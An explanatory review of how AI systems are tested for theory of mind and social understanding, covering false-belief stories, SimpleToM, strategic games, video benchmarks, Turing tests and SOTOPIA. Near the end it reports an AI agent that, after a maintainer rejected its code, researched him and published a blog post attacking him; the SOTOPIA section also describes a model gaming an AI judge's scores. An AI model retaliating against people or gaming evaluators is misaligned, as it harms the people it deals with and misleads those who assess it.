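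The argument also assumes that people pass the altered tasks. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues tested this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). They gave altered stories like Ullman's to GPT models, which did badly, and to 757 people, each of whom read one story. The people also failed on half of the alterations. Strachan and colleagues suggest that both people and models may have stuck to the familiar plot or overlooked physical facts, such as that the container was transparent.

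### Reluctance to commit to an answer

The altered stories were a side experiment. In their main study, Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 a set of established tests and compared the results with those of 250 people. They also wrote new items to check whether the models had memorised the published ones. GPT-4 did no worse on the new items.

People and models both made almost no mistakes on the standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and a set of stories about lies, misunderstandings and similar situations. It scored clearly lower than people only on recognising faux pas.

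In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just bought curtains for her new house and put them up. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the answer scored as correct is no. GPT-4 identified that Jill would be hurt, but it answered that what Lisa knew was unclear from the story. The two GPT models made the opposite mistake, answering that the speaker had known, in only 2 of 349 responses.

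Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might consider both possibilities but be unable to tell which was more likely, or it might identify the more likely one but not commit to it without proof. To test these, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 answered every item correctly, which supports the third explanation. They suspect that training GPT-4 to avoid making things up also made it less likely to guess.

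Llama 2, the weakest model on the other tests, scored higher than people on faux pas. But the correct answer to the key question, whether the speaker knew the fact that made her remark offensive, was always "no", so a model that assumed everyone was ignorant would get full marks. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark implied that the speaker didn't know, implied that she did, or gave no clue. GPT-4's answers shifted with the clues, as people's did. Llama 2 didn't distinguish stories that gave no clue from stories that implied the speaker knew, which showed that its high score had come from the design of the original test.

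GPT-4's low score reflects a problem with the test as much as with the model. The story never says what Lisa knew, so "unclear" is a defensible answer, and the score partly measured willingness to guess. That willingness is still part of social ability, because people often have to act on what others probably know. GPT-4 was also more cautious than people when the story gave no clue and caution was appropriate. It said it was unsure in 42 of 90 responses, while people did so in 28 of 303.

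### How newer models do

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini, newer models that can reason at length before they answer. Every model got full marks on the basic Sally–Anne stories. On the harder kind, which asks what one character thinks another believes, only Grok 3 mini lost marks. GPT-5 also made no mistakes on the stories about lies, sarcasm and double bluffs.

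Ullman's altered stories are public, so newer models may have trained on them. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote two new stories for each of seven kinds of change. Claude got full marks on five of the seven kinds and no marks on the other two. GPT-5 got 8.5 of 10 points on the same five kinds and 1 of 4 on the other two.

In one of the hard stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves it to a suitcase and goes out. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. It got no points, presumably because the flower was now on top of the suitcase, where Adu would see it on walking in. De Haan and colleagues think such changes are trivial only for someone who can picture the room. The item is also somewhat unfair, since Adu might well go to the chest before noticing the suitcase. The researchers gave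 the new stories only to models, so nobody knows how many people would give the same answer.

Claude's mistakes with its reasoning switched off are more informative. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. Claude said Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, pointing out that Jake had just put the toys in and knew the label was wrong. It evidently had the knowledge it needed but hadn't used it at first. De Haan and colleagues think extended reasoning similarly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach.

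Larger models also seem to do better on such tests without special training. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open models in which Sean Trott and colleagues found that sensitivity to what characters implicitly know increased with model size.

### Mary and the mouldy chips

Hendrycks and colleagues' sample question for theory of mind is about Mary and her can of mouldy Pringles. The same scenario also appears in *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that adds two more questions about her.

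The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. She isn't, because the can is sealed and opaque. The story doesn't mention this, so the model has to supply it. The second question is whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould. She will pay, because she doesn't know about the mould. The model is then told that Mary paid, and the third question is whether that was reasonable. Paying was reasonable given what she knew.

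Gu and colleagues used language models to write 3,600 stories of this kind and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. The stories cover situations such as second-hand sales, hospitals and locked phones. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
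|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

All five models nearly always correctly identified what the character knew. They were much worse at predicting what she would do, and most scored below chance when judging whether her behavior was reasonable. GPT-4o's score of 15% on those judgments is too low to come from guessing, so it must have judged Mary's purchase by the state of the chips instead of by what she knew, the same mistake three-year-olds make with the marble.

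GPT-4o made the same mistake in its written reasoning about another story. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. Asked to think step by step about what the neighbour will do, GPT-4o wrote that his main concern would be safety and predicted that he would call animal control. Its reasoning did not account for the fact that he did not know the snake was there.

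People who answered the questions for a sample of fifty stories were fairly consistent across all three, which is some evidence against the objection that the stories are misleading. The objection rests on Grice's maxim of relevance: a writer who mentions mould in a two-sentence story probably means it to matter, so a reader might expect Mary to find it. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Gu and colleagues had removed any story that a human checker found faulty. The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous, though three models scored below 30% on the question that uses it under every wording the researchers tried.

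When the prompt included the model's own answer about what Mary knew as a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it. GPT-4o also improved, but it still got only 42.2% of the judgements right. A general instruction to think step by step helped much less.

GPT-5, from August 2025, seems to be the newest leading model with a published SimpleToM score, so we don't know how GPT-6 Astra and its contemporaries would do. The most recent work on the benchmark uses small open models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question brought it to 69.7%. Gu and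 colleagues had got 88.1% and 38.5% from the same model without reminders, so the figures depend on the set-up, but the gap was large in both studies.

### Predicting a move and responding to it

A model that predicted a person's behaviour perfectly might still not act sensibly towards them. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them "functional" theory of mind. Testers can usually assume that the two go together in people, since someone who is sure that her opponent in rock paper scissors will play rock plays paper.

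Riemer and colleagues had language models play a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured what they call regret, the points a player misses by not making the best response:

regret per round = (points from the best response − points actually won) ÷ number of rounds

Against an opponent that always plays rock, paper earns 1 point every round. A player that chooses at random wins, draws and loses equally often, so it averages 0 points and has a regret of 1, the gap between its average score and the best possible one. Llama 2 70B correctly predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves, yet its regret was 0.97, almost the same as random play. A simple program that kept a table of past results had a regret of 0.08.

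Stating the opponent's next move in the prompt didn't fully solve the problem, since Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 played slightly better than the simple program, with a regret of 0.07, but predicted only 63.7% of the opponent's moves when asked. It also did badly against an opponent that reacted to its play. Riemer and colleagues see this as further reason to test prediction and adaptation separately, because neither guarantees the other.

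Their title says that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken, which is fair if a tester uses them to decide how a system will treat people. But the evidence about models is out of date. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had GPT-5 and several other models play against opponents that adapted to them. In one game, the model played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk. A program played the employer, choosing whether to inspect and trying to anticipate the employee's reactions. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but it caught up when the researchers asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

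GPT-5 also outperformed people at rock, paper, scissors against opponents of increasing sophistication, and adjusted its strategy to each. This shows that a leading model can now use its predictions of an opponent's moves to choose its own. But the human players had three seconds to choose each move, while GPT-5 could reason before answering, so its lead doesn't show that it understands opponents better than a person with time to think.

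In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally–Anne task by asking models to produce beliefs in the characters rather than infer them. The models couldn't talk to the characters, but could move objects and send people in and out of rooms. To make Sally believe that the marble is still in the basket, for example, a model has to get her out of the room before it moves the marble. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than people. Slater and colleagues had excluded anyone who failed two very easy practice tasks, so the people in the comparison had shown that they understood the exercise. But GPT-5's success varied more than theirs when the same task moved from, say, a hotel to a military base, even though the setting doesn't affect who saw what.

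### No ability, or an uneven one

Each of these failures could mean either that the models have no theory of mind and pass the standard tests by recognising familiar plots, or that they have the ability but don't apply it reliably.

The first reading was reasonable in early 2023, when models that had passed the original stories failed Ullman's altered versions. It has become harder to defend because newer models solve most of the newly written alterations, and GPT-5 can plan what other characters will come to believe. The human results also weaken it, because if failing an altered story proved that a system had no theory of mind, many of the 757 people in Strachan and colleagues' experiment would have none. Their failures may have had other causes, such as careless reading, but then a tester has to rule out similar causes in models.

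Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Sahin and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in two open models. They copied the output of individual heads from one story into another and checked whether the answer changed. They found a group of heads in the middle layers that responds when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Heads in later layers then pick out the old or the new location.

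The middle group also responds to outdated photographs and to computer code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. When Sahin and colleagues adjusted these heads using a signal taken from the photograph stories, the models' main answers about beliefs shifted at least as much as when the signal came from the belief stories. Memorised stories about Sally can't easily explain a mechanism that also works for code. The mechanism seems to track outdated records of any kind, not just beliefs, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have something specific to beliefs.

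The second reading fits more of the evidence, especially the cases in which a model corrects itself or improves after a reminder. But it can overstate the model's ability, because a reminder that Mary doesn't know about the mould supplies part of the inference that the test is meant to measure. Saxena and colleagues say that recovery after a hint doesn't prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and that continued failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. Worked examples, one form of help they tried, raised Llama's score for predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 66.0% but lowered its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

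An uneven ability to infer beliefs is still a serious shortcoming under the social criterion. A pharmacist's assistant would be dangerous if they could say, when asked, that a customer hadn't read the warning label, but otherwise behaved as though the customer had. A definition that requires understanding people "as people do" therefore has to cover how a system uses what it infers about someone's beliefs when nobody has asked about them, and a score on Sally–Anne questions is little evidence of that.

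It is uncertain how reliably people infer what others believe. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found only 17 studies, about a third of those it counted, that compared models with people on the same task. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested twenty adults from a Chinese survey panel, who read three stories and typed answers to questions about who believed what. They correctly answered 58.3% of the simplest belief questions and 31.7% of those that added another person's belief. The sample was very small and the stories were intricate, but people would have taken the same scores from a model as evidence that machines don't understand people.

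## Testing social cues in video and live conversation

In a written test, the writer has already noticed the cues and decided which ones matter, such as the mould in Mary's Pringles. At work, a man who invites a colleague somewhere has to notice for himself that she hesitated before replying, while also listening to her words and thinking about what to say next. Researchers have therefore also tested AI systems on video, where the cues can be seen and heard, and in live conversation.

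### Three-second clips of two people

In April 2025, news reports presented a study from Leyla Isik's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University as evidence that AI can't read social situations. The study, *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), used 250 silent, three-second clips of people in everyday situations. At least ten people rated each clip from 1 to 5 on several scales, such as whether the two people in it were facing each other, communicating or acting together, and how intense the emotion was. The raters agreed closely. The study scored models against the average ratings, and the raters' level of agreement set the highest score a model could be expected to reach.

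A neural network converts a picture into long lists of numbers. The researchers used 200 of the clips to fit a formula that predicted people's ratings from those numbers, then applied it to the other 50 clips and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A low correlation means that the network's numbers don't contain, in an easily usable form, the information people relied on. It doesn't show what a chatbot would say about the clip. The researchers didn't ask the models any questions, although Popular Science's *AI still can’t beat humans at reading social cues* reported that they had posed questions similar to the ones people answered.

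The researchers tested 348 image models, eight video models and more than twenty language models. The image models received seven still frames from each clip, and the language models received captions that people had written after watching the clips. The table shows correlations for the model with the best average, which used captions, and for the two best image models.

| Model | Size of the scene | Facing each other | Communicating | Acting together | Emotional intensity |
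|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (captions) | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| CLIP (images) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| DeiT3 (images) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The image models predicted the size of the scene well but were poor at predicting whether people were acting together. Video models were slightly better than image models at predicting communication and emotion, but not most of the other scales. Larger vision models did no better than smaller ones.

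The language models' lead on the social scales is less impressive than it looks, because they worked from captions written by people who had watched the videos. Those people were instructed to describe "actions and interactions", so a caption might state that two people were talking. Shuffling the words in the captions made predictions significantly worse on only two of the eight scales, which suggests that for the most part the models relied on which words appeared, not on their order.

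### Missing movement or missing depth

Garcia and colleagues suspect that the vision models failed because their training never required them to keep track of people, objects and the relations between them. According to a news report, *AI understands many things… except for human social interactions* (2025), the researchers also explain the failure by the fact that AI networks are mostly inspired by brain regions that process still images, whereas other regions process moving social scenes.

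A later study of the same clips makes movement look less important. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) used software to estimate the 3D positions of 45 points on each person's body. These positions outperformed 99% of more than 350 vision models at predicting ratings of whether people were facing each other, and 98% at predicting ratings of physical interaction. Their lead over the average model was statistically significant only for the ratings of whether people were facing each other.

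Qin and Isik then reduced the 270 numbers for each clip to twelve, which gave each person's location and the direction they faced. The twelve numbers did almost as well as the full set. When the researchers left out depth, the correlations fell by an average of 0.29. They had averaged the body positions over each clip, which removed any information about movement, so missing information about movement can't be the main reason the vision models did worse. The models seem to have lacked a usable record of where the bodies were in space. The small number of clips may have exaggerated the difference, because a dozen well-chosen numbers are easier to fit to so few clips than several thousand.

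Isik told Popular Science that the findings mattered for any AI that has to recognize what people around it are doing. The concern is reasonable for the models she tested, but most were open models, some several years old, and they did not include the latest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. There seem to be no published results for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 on these clips. The best evidence about newer models comes from two other video tests.

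### Friends or strangers

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asks viewers to judge whether two people had met before. This question has a factual answer, whereas the answer key in the Johns Hopkins study was people's opinion. The viewers watched 20-second clips of 96 pairs discussing a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Half the pairs already knew each other. Since every pair had the same kind of topic, their words revealed little about whether they had met, and viewers had to rely on how the two people behaved. Earlier research had found, for example, that friends laugh together more than strangers do, and that long gaps in conversation are awkward for strangers but not for friends.

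About ninety people judged each of three versions: a transcript, a sound recording, and a video with sound. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Version | Average person | Majority vote of the people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 50 | 51 | 56 |
| Sound | 56 | 64 | 67 |
| Video with sound | 61 | 72 | 67 |

None of the differences between the best model and the majority vote is statistically significant. The majority vote is also a high standard, because only one of the 92 people who watched the videos beat it. The best model on video, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored higher than the average viewer, a much better result than the headlines of 2025 would suggest. But only five model set-ups could take video, and the other four scored between 53% and 58%, too close to chance to count as success. Choosing the best model after seeing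 the results also slightly inflates its score.

Gemini correctly identified 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the pairs who knew each other, while the majority vote was right about roughly seven in ten of both. Girard and colleagues used a statistic that separates the ability to tell two groups apart from a preference for one answer, and on that measure Gemini (1.12) and the majority vote (1.16) were nearly equal. Gemini could therefore have scored higher by answering "familiar" more often, without getting better at telling the two groups apart.

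The people improved by about 4.5 points when they could see the pair as well as hear them. The best models did no better with video, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 67% with sound alone to 57% with video. This fits the Johns Hopkins finding that models miss body language, although 96 clips are too few to be sure. People also seem to be poor judges of their own ability, since those who rated themselves as socially perceptive did no better than others with sound or video.

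### Who is talking to whom

Group conversations are harder to follow than conversations between two people because a viewer also has to track who is addressing whom. *MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on videos from wearable cameras and videos of Werewolf, a game in which players try to expose the liars among them. A player might say "I think he is the robber" to one person about another, and the model has to identify the speaker, the listener and "he". Other questions concern changes, such as whether someone who was talking to the camera wearer has started talking to somebody else.

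Gemini 4 Argon, one of the strongest models of late 2026, averaged 66% on the twelve main tasks. It mixed up who had said what and often missed when a speaker turned away from the camera wearer. This suggests that a leading model would have trouble at a crowded party, where answering a remark meant for someone else is an obvious social mistake. The score doesn't by itself show that Gemini does worse than people, who also lose track of who "he" is when several players talk at once.

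Du and colleagues then further trained four smaller models on the benchmark's about 28,000 practice questions. One of them, D-ORCA-8B, rose from 38% to 63% on the main tasks and overtook Gemini on the yes-or-no questions, 80% to 77%. Following who is addressing whom therefore seems to depend heavily on relevant practice. If a small model can nearly catch up with a leading one through such training, skill with these cues is not good evidence of general intelligence.

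### Turing's imitation game

Watching a conversation is also easier than taking part in one, because a viewer doesn't have to reply. The best-known test of a machine that does reply is the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?" In the party game it was based on, a man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator exchanges typed messages with both to find out which is the woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to mislead them. Turing proposed replacing the man with a machine and seeing whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

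In the version of the Turing test that researchers now treat as standard, the interrogator chats with a person and a machine, both claiming to be human, and has to pick the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell the two apart. Turing separately predicted that, by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, but he did not offer this as the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction is the source of the common claim that a machine need only fool 30% of judges in five minutes.

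Many trials have used a simpler game in which the judge has one partner and decides whether it is human or a machine. In one of these trials, judges took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time. But the judge has nobody to compare the partner with, and can call every partner human without noticing the mistake.

### How GPT-4.5 passed

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the full game. They first circulated their results in 2025. Their 284 participants were psychology students at the University of California San Diego and paid online workers, who took turns as interrogators and as the humans being questioned. The interrogator saw two chats side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was with the human and gave a reason. The median game had eight messages.

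Jones and Bergen gave some of the models only basic instructions and background, including the goal of convincing the judge that they were human. They told others to also act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. To check the judges, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. They later ran a second trial with fifteen-minute chats, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

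| System | Five-minute chats | Fifteen-minute chats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Judges would pick a machine that was indistinguishable from people as the human about 50% of the time. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than that, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. They usually identified ELIZA as a machine, which suggests they weren't careless, and tripling the length of the chats didn't help them identify the newer models.

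In 61% of games, the judges made small talk about the other party's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, or tried out a joke. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts also had more to do with conversation than with knowledge or reasoning. The most common kind, at 27%, concerned the style of the language, such as a typo, and 23% concerned how the conversation flowed, while some judges said only that they could tell.

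Judges sometimes decided a witness was human because it didn't know something, and these verdicts were among the most accurate. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few people tried either. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen told UC San Diego's news service that the models won by making the mistakes a person would make, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

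This is evidence of social ability, because GPT-4.5 kept up a character in conversation with strangers who were trying to catch it out, with no fixed set of right answers. But the researchers had worked out beforehand what sort of character would be convincing, after trying five prompts on seven models, and without that help GPT-4.5 lost most of its games. Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". Guessing how one will come across to a stranger is an important part of theory of mind, and in this trial people did most of that for the model. The human witnesses were not told to play a character, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been.

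Typing also removed most of the cues that a viewer of the Johns Hopkins clips could use. There was no face or tone of voice. The software delayed each of the machine's messages according to its length, so a pause like the colleague's would not have been a social cue.

The students were harder to fool than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus slang and places to have lunch. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has since passed the three-party test in Finland. It argues that the more interesting questions are which signs of humanness the judges relied on and whether the same model would pass in other social settings. When the AGI Society reviewed the evidence on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

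### French's seagulls

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the Turing test checks whether something is human, not whether it is intelligent. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, he imagined an island where the only flying things anyone has seen are seagulls. The island's philosophers decide that a machine can fly if nobody watching a radar screen can tell it from a seagull. Anything that passes can fly, but helicopters, bats and jet aircraft all fail. Similarly, French thought, a highly intelligent machine could fail the Turing test because it wasn't intelligent in a human way.

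French also explained how an interrogator could always expose the machine. She would first ask a sample of people to rate things that nobody discusses, such as how well the name "Flugly" would suit a glamorous film star or a child's teddy bear. People give similar answers because the sound of the word evokes associations from a lifetime of experience. He thought that a machine would need to have lived much as we do to give the same ratings.

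Jones and Bergen's results support French's first argument. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with and without the persona, but its success rate doubled when it was instructed to use slang and act shy. The persona didn't add intelligence in any ordinary sense. A definition of AGI that requires a system to understand people "as people do" has a similar problem if testers check it by whether the system seems human, because a machine that understood everyone in the room would still fail the imitation game if it answered honestly when asked whether it was human.

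French's second argument has held up less well, since language models learn many human associations from text without lived experience. The trial didn't refute it, because nobody polled people beforehand or looked for unusual associations. It showed only that ordinary judges don't identify the machine by chatting about their day, which is a less demanding test than French had in mind.

### Getting what you want from someone

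SOTOPIA, a simulated social world that Xuhui Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests language models on goals people often have in conversation, such as getting a lower price or an apology while staying on good terms. Two characters, each with a personality and a private goal, meet in a described situation. For example, a buyer and a seller might each have a target price that the other doesn't know. The characters take turns talking or acting until one of them leaves or they run out of turns.

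Each character then gets seven scores. One rates how well it achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. The others cover whether the character behaved believably, learned anything useful, kept its secrets, obeyed social rules, gained materially, and improved or damaged the relationship. A seller who gets the full price by threatening the buyer would score well on the goal and badly on the relationship. Scoring these separately is sensible because there is no single right reply to a hint, and a tactful person may have to give up part of what they want.

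In SOTOPIA's hardest situations, GPT-4 achieved its goals less well than people did and used far more words per turn. Those results are old, and scores for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find.

Later work on SOTOPIA revealed two problems that also apply to newer models. The first is that a model trained on a judge's preferences can learn to get high scores from that judge without a matching improvement in skill, which is hard to detect without human raters. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to score most of the conversations, and its scores for achieving goals agreed fairly well with people's. In 2024, a related team trained a small model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. GPT-4 then scored the small model nearly as high as itself at achieving goals, but human raters rated it less highly.

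The other problem is that one model can write both sides of a conversation. In a 2024 follow-up, Zhou and colleagues found that simulated characters achieved their goals much more easily when a single model controlled both and could see both private goals than when separate models played them without seeing each other's goals. Most real negotiations are difficult because people don't know what the other person wants, so a simulation that reveals both goals tests how well a model writes dialogue rather than how well it infers those goals.

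### Knowing when to laugh

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks. The first is to watch a new mainstream film without having read any reviews, follow its plot twists, know when to laugh, explain the characters' conflicts and motives, and summarise the film without giving away the ending or inventing anything. The second is to understand a new novel in much the same way. The rest include writing legal briefs with no made-up cases, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, producing prize-worthy books and screenplays, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

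The film task combines most of the difficulties in the tests above. A viewer has to remember for two hours who knows what, notice a glance that will matter later, and recognise a joke without a list of possible punchlines. The task also avoids contamination if the film is new. But scoring "know when to laugh" requires an answer key, and cinema audiences don't all laugh at the same moments. A fair test would compare the system's timing with that of several audiences and accept about as much disagreement as the audiences show with each other.

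The pass mark is eight tasks out of ten, which Marcus and Brundage regard as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, according to the AGI Society. A system could therefore pass while failing both the film and the novel, the two tasks that most directly test whether it understands people. To do so, it would have to write a prize-worthy novel without being able to follow one, which is hard to imagine.

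The bet has a year left. AI has progressed furthest on the technical tasks. The AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model generated the proof, and the company then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles resemble small video games without instructions. The AGI Society also warns that abilities spread across several systems don't belong to any one of them, which matters for any list of tasks like this one. No trial of the film task seems to have been published, even though Marcus cited the list in his reply to Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived.

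### An agent that took a refusal badly

Deployed systems face social situations that nobody has listed for them in advance. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The project wanted a person to take responsibility for every contribution, and it had set this easy task aside for human newcomers to learn on. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and suggesting that he felt threatened and was protecting his territory.

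Shambaugh couldn't rule out that the agent's owner had told it to write the post, so the case doesn't prove what the agent would do unprompted. The post still shows an odd mixture of abilities. Inventing a motive for Shambaugh and guessing what would embarrass him in front of other programmers required some theory of mind. But the agent missed that the task was meant to give a beginner some practice, and it treated an ordinary refusal as an injustice. It could probably have answered a multiple-choice question about why maintainers set easy work aside for newcomers. The agent later posted an apology.

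## Who decides the right answer in a test of social understanding

An arithmetic answer is right or wrong no matter how many people agree with it, but nothing similar settles how sorry the colleague was to miss the housewarming, or how much of an apology the AI agent owed Scott Shambaugh. Some social questions have factual answers that a tester can look up, such as whether two people in a video had met before. More often, the question is about fictional people, who have no feelings to check, or about what someone should do, which depends partly on what the people around them expect. The tester's choice of correct answer can then determine whether a machine appears to understand people better than people do.

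### A century of testing social intelligence

The psychologist E. L. Thorndike popularised the idea of a separate social ability in 1920. He divided intelligence into the ability to manage ideas, objects and people, and called the last of these social intelligence, according to Kihlstrom, Cantor and Sternberg (2000), in *Social Intelligence*. The best-known early test of social intelligence was the George Washington Social Intelligence Test of 1926. It had sections on judgement in social situations, memory for names and faces, and observation of human behaviour, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence, Social*.

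Scores on the test depended so heavily on verbal skill that researchers had trouble telling social intelligence from verbal ability. Robert L. Thorndike noted that critics also faulted the test's low correlation with other tests. A good test of a separate ability should correlate strongly with other tests of that ability and only weakly with a vocabulary test. Separating social intelligence from verbal ability is even harder with language models, which learn almost everything they know from text and so have an advantage on any social test that mostly measures verbal skill.

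The psychologist Frank Landy, in *History, Her Story*, describes the research up to the early 1960s as a "largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with the 1926 test. By 1960, most leading specialists in mental testing had dismissed the idea of social intelligence, but J. P. Guilford had not. Two members of his team, Maureen O'Sullivan and Richard de Mille, built 23 new tests from photographs, sounds, cartoons and drawings, and identified the five separate abilities they had predicted. Lee Cronbach, whose criticism had helped discredit the field, accepted in 1970 that at least one of the five was clearly distinct.

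This work had largely stopped by the early 1970s, before psychologists had settled the question. O'Sullivan told Landy that she "had a life to get on with", and recalled that video equipment was clumsy and good photographs were very expensive. In 1987, Cantor and Kihlstrom redefined social intelligence as a person's fund of knowledge about the social world. By that definition, a language model trained on millions of accounts of how people behave should do very well.

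### Three ways to make an answer key

Test designers can get their answers from experts, from a theory or from a vote.

Experts wrote the answer key for the Situational Test of Emotion Management. In one question, Surbhi starts a new job where nobody is particularly friendly. The test-taker chooses the most effective response for him: have fun with his friends after work, concentrate on the job, make an effort to talk to people, or leave for a better workplace. Experts may know better than most people what tends to help. But they often share training and a culture, and their advice may not suit an office where people expect newcomers to keep quiet.

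Test designers can derive the right answer from a theory. In one item from the companion Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose what he most likely feels from options that include joy, hope and relief. The answer key is based on appraisal theory, in which emotions depend on how people evaluate what happens to them. The keyed answer is relief because Alfonso would see that something unwanted has ended. Anyone can inspect this reasoning, but "joy" is wrong only if the theory distinguishes joy from relief correctly.

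A majority vote suits questions about customs, because whether it is rude to take a phone call at dinner depends largely on what most diners think. It is less suitable for questions about one person's feelings, since most observers can be wrong about her, and someone who notices what everybody else has missed loses a point. A vote may also produce no majority. Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and Cercas Curry (2024), in *Language Model Council*, point out that people often fail to reach one on tasks that involve emotional intelligence.

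### Beating people by knowing the norm

Suppose 60% of people choose answer A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. If only A earns a point, the average person scores 0.60, while a system that always predicts the most common answer scores 1.

Some tests give partial credit equal to the share of people who chose the same answer. If 60% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C, their average score is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.46, while a system that chooses A gets 0.60.

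| Scoring rule | Average person | System that always chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| One point for A, nothing for B or C | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Credit equal to the share who chose the answer | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The system beats the average person under both rules because it picks the most common answer. It may be no better at working out what a particular person feels. If people were asked how they would feel about a surprise party, and all answered honestly, the system would be wrong about 40% of them. A system that chose A, B and C as often as people do would score the same as the average person. A definition that requires understanding people "as people do" doesn't specify which of the two systems would qualify.

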